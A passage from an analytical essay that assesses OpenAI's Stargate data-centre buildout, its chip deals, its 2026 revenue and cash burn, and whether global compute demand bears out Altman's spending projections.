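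The Wall Street Journal also found in July 2025 that the SoftBank venture had not completed any data-centre deals and had cut its near-term goal to one small data centre by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. If the planned site was Lordstown, the venture missed that smaller goal too. *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas* recounted that Ed Zitron, a writer and frequent critic of OpenAI, had asked what the company would do after raising $19 billion for Stargate, since it was losing more than $5 billion a year.

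Musk was right that the partners could not spend $100 billion at once, but if he meant that the project would stall for lack of money, he was wrong. Developers rarely have the full cost of a project in cash at the start, and SoftBank found $30 billion for OpenAI itself in February 2026. Most of the hardware didn't depend on SoftBank, because Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and was to own them at four of the other six sites.

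Epoch's cost estimates suggest that OpenAI could build the full 10 GW for little more than half of the $500 billion. Epoch's figures work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power at every site it has priced. The five sites with estimates would cost $220 billion together and supply about 8 GW of facility power, or $28 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $50 billion implied by Stargate's own figures. Epoch's estimates and the $500 billion may cover different things, since OpenAI never itemised its figure. But if Stargate reaches 10 GW by 2029 without spending $500 billion, a reader who treats the two as the same promise could judge it either kept or broken.

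### The chip deals

The letter of intent with Nvidia lasted less than five months. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026) cited a late January 2026 Wall Street Journal report that talks over the $100 billion investment had broken down after people inside Nvidia raised concerns. eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) reported that by 20 February the companies had replaced the plan with a simpler $30 billion purchase of shares. OpenAI confirmed the $30 billion a week later in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), as part of a $110 billion funding round.

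OpenAI said in the same announcement that it would use 3 GW of Nvidia systems for inference and 2 GW for training, but gave no dates. That total is half the 10 GW in the letter, though it is slightly better evidence of demand because Nvidia no longer planned to provide $10 billion each time OpenAI installed another gigawatt.

OpenAI and Nvidia were more specific about the first gigawatt, which they said they would deploy in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin, the generation of chips after those at Abilene. Vera Rubin systems were shipping to OpenAI and others, and OpenAI planned to use them at scale in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*. But a gigawatt is nearly the whole capacity of Abilene, which runs on the older chips, and Epoch expects Vera Rubin to reach its first Stargate site, Shackelford, in August 2027. If OpenAI gets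 its first gigawatt by 31 December, most of it must be in data centres that belong to Microsoft, CoreWeave or other suppliers.

AMD's and Broadcom's commitments were easier to meet. Deployment only had to start in the second half of 2026, both for AMD's first gigawatt and for Jalapeño, the chip Broadcom is building with OpenAI. A few working racks before the new year would satisfy either commitment, but would be very little evidence of whether AMD's full 6 GW or Broadcom's 10 GW will follow. Epoch's directory identifies only Nvidia chips at Stargate sites. AMD's progress will be easy to check later because OpenAI's first batch of AMD shares depends on it.

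### A bigger lease in Ohio

While these deliveries were getting under way, OpenAI signed for much more capacity. In January 2026 it had leased the 1.2 GW Milam County site from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, and OpenAI and SoftBank had each invested $500 million in SB Energy, according to OpenAI (2026). On 17 August it took a 20-year lease on another SB Energy campus, on and around a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. The campus's computing capacity is about 8 GW of IT power, according to OpenAI (2026). The 10 GW figure in headlines refers to the new power supply that SB Energy plans for the campus.

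This lease nearly doubled the capacity OpenAI had under contract, but will add no operating capacity for at least a year. The first 800 MW should be available in 2028 and the rest by 2032, so about nine-tenths of the campus's capacity falls outside Stargate's original four years. Construction also depends on permits, environmental reviews, financing and new power plants.

OpenAI starts paying only when finished capacity becomes available. If it abandons the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of the developer's loss on a sale (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That guarantee supports the first 4.25 GW. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* reported that Nvidia had earlier discussed a $250 billion guarantee for the whole project and cut it after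 its investors objected.

The lease is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's expected needs than its size suggests, because someone else bears much of the cost of backing out. It is stronger evidence of what Nvidia expects. Jensen Huang thought in 2024 that faster chips would make $7 trillion unnecessary, but two and a half years later his company was prepared to risk up to $105 billion on half of a single campus. Nvidia also had a sales incentive, because the campus will use only its chips.

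### Projects that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI has also withdrawn from some projects. It had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI reported that Microsoft took up the adjacent 900 MW site with Crusoe, the company that built Abilene. This change counts against OpenAI's plan for Abilene but not against the general forecast that companies would want more compute, since Microsoft wanted the same location.

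OpenAI also stepped back from smaller Stargate projects in the UK and Norway. Neither withdrawal affects the 10 GW score, which covers only American capacity, but they show that OpenAI can withdraw from an announced Stargate site without changing the headline total, as long as it signs enough new contracts to replace the lost capacity.

### After the midterm elections

By late 2026, permission to build data centres was becoming harder to get. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused new grid connections for them. In the midterm elections on 3 November, voters in about 25 localities, 18 of them Ohio municipalities, passed some 28 measures against data centres, according to Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*. Most of the measures set limits on size. Voters in Sunbury, Ohio, banned data centres above 25 MW by 79% to 21%, and Grove City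 now requires a public vote on anything over 20 MW. Such rules still allow small data centres but block gigawatt campuses unless residents agree to them.

OpenAI's executives met the next day and discussed whether to revise their expectations for computing capacity in 2027, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing one person familiar with the matter. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), which summarised the report, added that the company had not announced any cuts, delays or cancellations.

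Two days after the vote, OpenAI publicly promised local communities that it would pay for the power and grid equipment of the campuses it owns and operates, and post financial guarantees so that other electricity customers would not pay for an abandoned project. The promises address rising electricity bills, the main reason people gave for opposing data centres. But the promise to pay for equipment does not extend to campuses that other companies own and operate. SB Energy will own and operate the Ohio campus, so OpenAI had to make a separate commitment that SB Energy would pay for the grid upgrades there.

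On 6 November, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told CNBC that the company would continue its data-center expansion. "We are going to keep building out those relationships with communities", she said, so that OpenAI could get the compute it needs (Reuters, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026). Ten days later, Altman admitted that Silicon Valley's pitch to the world about AI had fallen short (AFP, *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers*, 2026).

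Friar's statement is compatible with the Journal's report, because OpenAI can keep building and still expect less capacity in 2027. But the elections probably matter more for capacity after 2027. The Stargate buildings that could open in 2027 are mostly in Texas and were under construction long before the vote. The Shackelford site will generate its own electricity from gas, and SB Energy plans to supply most of the Milam County site's power itself, so a pause on grid connections should affect them less than most sites. The Ohio campus is more exposed, because everything beyond its first 800 MW needs power plants and transmission lines that don't exist yet.

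## Whether demand bore the figures out

Altman's $1.4 trillion figure assumes that more compute makes better models, that people use better models more, that their use brings in revenue, and that this revenue, or lenders who expect it, will pay for more compute. OpenAI argued along these lines when it raised $110 billion in February 2026, writing that it needed compute, distribution and capital to meet surging demand. By late 2026, the evidence that people would use the models was much stronger than the evidence that anyone could pay for all the compute.

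### From compute to revenue

Few people in the industry dispute that more compute makes better models. Researchers have repeatedly found that language models predict text better when trained with more compute, though each further gain takes more compute than the last. But progress also depends on better methods, which must account for much of the tenfold yearly fall in AI prices that Altman describes, since chips don't get ten times cheaper every year. Most of the Nvidia capacity OpenAI announced in February is for inference, and the case for that capacity depends mainly on how much people use the models.

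Use has grown quickly. By late February, OpenAI had 9 million paying business users, and 1.6 million people a week were using Codex, its coding tool, more than three times as many as at the start of the year. In October, Altman told Samsung's executives that the heaviest user went through about 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) a month in early 2020 and 100 billion a month in early 2026. That millionfold increase compares only the heaviest users, so it is a poor guide to average use. OpenAI has also been cutting prices, so better models can't account for all of the growth.

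OpenAI's revenue has also grown. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company took in $13 billion in 2025, beating its own target. According to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), revenue rose 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, and almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion. The second-quarter figures imply revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, or $23 billion a year, so Altman's prediction that annualised revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025 was probably right.

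OpenAI did worse against its later targets. It had indicated to investors that its annualised revenue for September was $70 billion, then told them in October that the figure was $20 billion lower, at $50 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Annualised revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026). Both $50 billion figures are rounded, so revenue may have grown somewhat in those two months, but OpenAI had evidently expected much more growth.

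Revenue for 2026 as a whole looks better. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected roughly $36 billion for the year. The first three quarters add up to about $22.4 billion, and a fourth quarter at an annual rate of $50 billion would bring the total to about $35 billion.

Some of OpenAI's missing revenue may have gone to its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter. The comparison overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts all the sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. But Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in a quarter, so OpenAI's shortfall is poor evidence that customers in general wanted less AI than expected.

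### Who pays for the compute

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some expenses, was $10.9 billion in the third quarter. The loss was larger than in the second quarter, but OpenAI's spending on this measure fell from $2.50 to about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter and an unadjusted operating loss of $567 million, so at least one AI company can come close to covering its current costs from sales.

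OpenAI will need outside money for years. It is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than an earlier projection, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The $110 billion it raised in February is nominally enough to cover both years. But $80 billion of that came from Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell compute to OpenAI, so the round is weaker evidence of what independent investors think.

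The plan for later years depends heavily on growth. In the July presentation, OpenAI projected $350 billion of revenue in 2030, compared with $200 billion in the projections Senator Warren had used. To reach $350 billion from $36 billion in 2026, revenue has to grow about 77% a year for four years. That is slower than the roughly 2.7-fold growth expected in 2026, but very fast for a company of that size. Steady growth at 77% would bring in about $760 billion from 2026 through 2030. At 50% a year, the total would be about $475 billion, and OpenAI would have to raise the difference or buy less compute.

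OpenAI's suppliers do much of the borrowing. Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion in debt and shares, and CoreWeave, which also funds its expansion mainly with outside money and customers' prepayments, spent $5.7 billion more cash than it took in during the second quarter, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*). Hoffman (2026) wrote in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* that "fear and exasperation" among the boom's lenders was "sharpening noticeably" by October. Wary lenders usually ask for higher interest or a guarantor before they refuse to lend, and Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus fits that pattern.

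### Was $600 billion a cut?

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Altman had announced $1.4 trillion a few months earlier, but that figure covered eight years and the new one covers about five, so the shorter period accounts for part of the 57% difference.

Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion for 2026 to 2030. On that basis, OpenAI's $600 billion plan was a 31% cut. That probably overstates the cut, because OpenAI was expected to spend less in 2026, when most of its sites were still under construction, than in 2033. If spending rose each year by an amount equal to 2026 spending, the first five years would account for 15/36 of the total, or $583 billion, and the $600 billion plan would not be a cut.

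In July, OpenAI raised its projection of compute spending to $750 billion by 2030, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A presentation from the same month, which OpenAI prepared for a computing deal and the Financial Times obtained, put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

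| OpenAI's projection to 2030 | If the $1.4 trillion was spread evenly ($875 billion by 2030) | If it rose steadily ($583 billion by 2030) |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion (February 2026) | 31% lower | 3% higher |
| $750 billion (July 2026) | 14% lower | 29% higher |
| $856 billion (July 2026 presentation) | 2% lower | 47% higher |

The three projections may not cover the same things. Stan notes that the February figure was for "compute" and the $856 billion was for computing power and infrastructure, so part of the increase could come from a change of definition. Altman's $1.4 trillion was a third measure, total cost of ownership. OpenAI never published a yearly schedule for it, so nobody outside the company can tell which column of the table is closer.

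The later contracts suggest that at least some of the increase was real. OpenAI expanded its Amazon deal from $38 billion to $138 billion over eight years, including 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips. In September, an unnamed person familiar with the figures told the New York Times that OpenAI was still very short of compute.

Between May and July, OpenAI also lowered its projection of the cash it would burn by 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion, while expecting to spend more on compute. Partners finance much of the construction, so OpenAI pays for it later, as rent. The latest report puts cash burn for 2026 at $45 billion, which suggests that the July estimate may already be too low.

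### The market outside OpenAI

Worldwide demand for compute could be as high as Altman said even if OpenAI misses every target it has set. The broadest measure of that demand is worldwide chip sales. When the Wall Street Journal reported the $7 trillion figure in February 2024, it said annual chip sales were expected to reach $1 trillion by 2030. Sales passed $1 trillion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* that sales in the third quarter alone were $517.7 billion. That is almost as much as in all of 2023.

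World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, now expects global chip sales of $1.8 trillion in 2026 and $2.6 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). At the 2026 rate, $7 trillion is less than four years of sales, down from thirteen at the 2023 rate.

These totals overstate how much more computing power the world is buying. WSTS expects memory sales to rise 345% in 2026, to $1.02 trillion, but sales of logic chips, the category that includes GPUs, to rise only 55%, to $464.5 billion, according to IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026). Memory accounts for nearly four-fifths of the year's increase in semiconductor sales. New fabs take years to build, so manufacturers can't more than quadruple memory output in one year. Memory is in short supply, and most of the increase in its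 sales must come from higher prices.

Chip sales would have reached the Journal's $1 trillion early even without the memory boom. If memory sales had stayed at their 2025 level of about $230 billion, the 2026 total would still be just over $1 trillion.

Suppliers' order books point the same way. Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, collected several of them:

- Nvidia had $96.2 billion of revenue in its second quarter and expected about $108 billion in the third.
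- Micron, which makes memory, had buyers committed to more than 75% of its shipments for fiscal 2027 and could not say when supply would catch up with demand.
- Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, had "basically booked out" 2027, and customers were already ordering for 2028.

Cloud companies were also spending more. Oracle expects net capital spending of about $70 billion in its 2027 financial year, and in July Google raised its capital spending forecast because compute was still scarce, according to DIGITIMES.

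Anthropic, OpenAI's largest rival, has made spending commitments on a similar scale. In September 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared $517 billion of Anthropic's compute deals with OpenAI's $750 billion. In November, Fortune reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in a securities filing. That figure covers more than compute, so the difference between the two Anthropic totals is not all new compute deals.

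This evidence depends more on OpenAI than it appears to. Oracle has $638 billion of unfulfilled contracts, and its OpenAI deal, worth more than $300 billion, could account for nearly half. Jensen Huang said in August that OpenAI had committed to large deployments of Nvidia systems through 2030, which Duprey puts at about 12 GW. Nvidia also expects AI labs that it supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business next year. If OpenAI and Anthropic both bought much less than planned, most of these order books would shrink together.

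### Altman's warning about double counting

On 31 October 2026, Altman met about 50 Samsung executives near Seoul, and one asked whether demand for AI, memory and data centres might level off over the next five to ten years. According to a record of the meeting obtained by the Korean newspaper Financial News (박 and 임 (2026), in *'AI 단기 거품론' 시인한 올트먼… "장기적으론 수요 폭발"*), he predicted short-term ups and downs. He said that some demand had been counted twice and that only OpenAI and Anthropic were really driving large increases, so supply shocks and an unstable period could follow.

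He repeated the warning in public on 16 November. He said that many companies now make chips and that all of them are talking to the supply chain "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips" (Duprey).

Suppose OpenAI needs 1 GW of chips next year and is negotiating with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. If each chipmaker expects to win the order, each asks Samsung for enough memory for 1 GW. Samsung then sees 3 GW of demand, and if it expands to meet all of it, two-thirds of the new memory has no buyer. OpenAI helped create this confusion in 2025 by announcing large, mostly non-binding deals with all three chipmakers.

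Altman did not predict a lasting fall in demand on either occasion. He told Samsung that demand for AI would grow enormously in the long run and that chips and data centres would be the main limits for the next few years. He also asked for more investment in the supply chain. On 16 November he said demand for data centres was still solid, but he was worried about timing.

He also has an interest in both his reassurance about the long run and his warning about other people's forecasts. When memory makers build more, the price falls, which benefits a company that buys memory. And if only two customers' orders are real, Samsung has good reason to serve those two first. These interests don't make him wrong, but his warning deserves more weight than his reassurance, because the warning could also make suppliers more cautious about building for OpenAI.

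### Shortage and glut together

In the weeks around Altman's warning, some sellers had more computing power than they could rent out. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some AI startups had rented too many servers and were quietly trying to pass them on. A summary of that report, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), added that one of them was a well-known startup earning tens of millions of dollars a month. These startups had signed long contracts while chips were scarce, and they kept paying when the servers sat idle between training runs. Prices for multi-year rentals were also falling.

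Other buyers still couldn't get all the chips and computing power they wanted. Samsung had sold its entire 2027 output of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and Altman's visit produced no announced deal for more, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. Startups that rent computing power and resell it were finding it harder to secure enough, and some had begun buying their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. Huang had said a few months earlier that supply could meet only about 70% of demand.

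Both sets of reports can be accurate because compute isn't a single product. A startup with a few thousand spare GPUs until March can't supply OpenAI with a gigawatt of new chips for five years. Memory makers can also be short of capacity for next year's chips while this year's chips sit unsold.

Falling rental prices are the most worrying sign for Altman's forecast, since a shortage should push them up. But the resale market is still small, and the brokers describing it make their money from resales. The evidence suggests that some companies bought too much, but it doesn't yet show that the industry as a whole has built too much. A general glut could well begin this way, though.

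### When suppliers act on the forecast

When a company as large as OpenAI forecasts its own purchases, suppliers build capacity because of the forecast. Its accuracy is very hard to judge because it influences the outcome it predicts.

Suppose OpenAI says it will need 10 GW and its suppliers believe it. They build 10 GW, the price of compute falls, customers use more of it, and OpenAI fills the capacity. The forecast looks right, though it might not have come true if OpenAI hadn't announced it. If the suppliers are sceptical and build only 6 GW, OpenAI can use only 6 GW. The forecast then looks too high, but OpenAI can point to the shortage as proof that it was right. And if the suppliers build 10 GW but customers don't use it all, the forecast has helped to cause a glut.

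Suppliers sometimes take on risk to help a forecast come true, as Nvidia did with its guarantee for the Ohio campus. If the campus opens on time, its size will be evidence of Nvidia's willingness to take risks as well as demand for AI.

Forecasters with no stake in OpenAI's plans have also struggled to predict demand. Between the spring and December of 2026, WSTS raised its estimate of that year's chip sales by $292 billion, or almost a fifth.

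A buyer's forecast can distort quantity more easily than price. If data centres fill up at rents that cover the cost of building them, customers wanted that much compute. If they fill up only after rents drop below cost, Altman will have been right about how much compute the world would use, but his suppliers and their lenders will have taken the losses. OpenAI's own prices should also be checked against its costs, because Altman told Samsung he plans to win by selling tokens in huge volumes at low margins, and investors are covering the company's losses for now.
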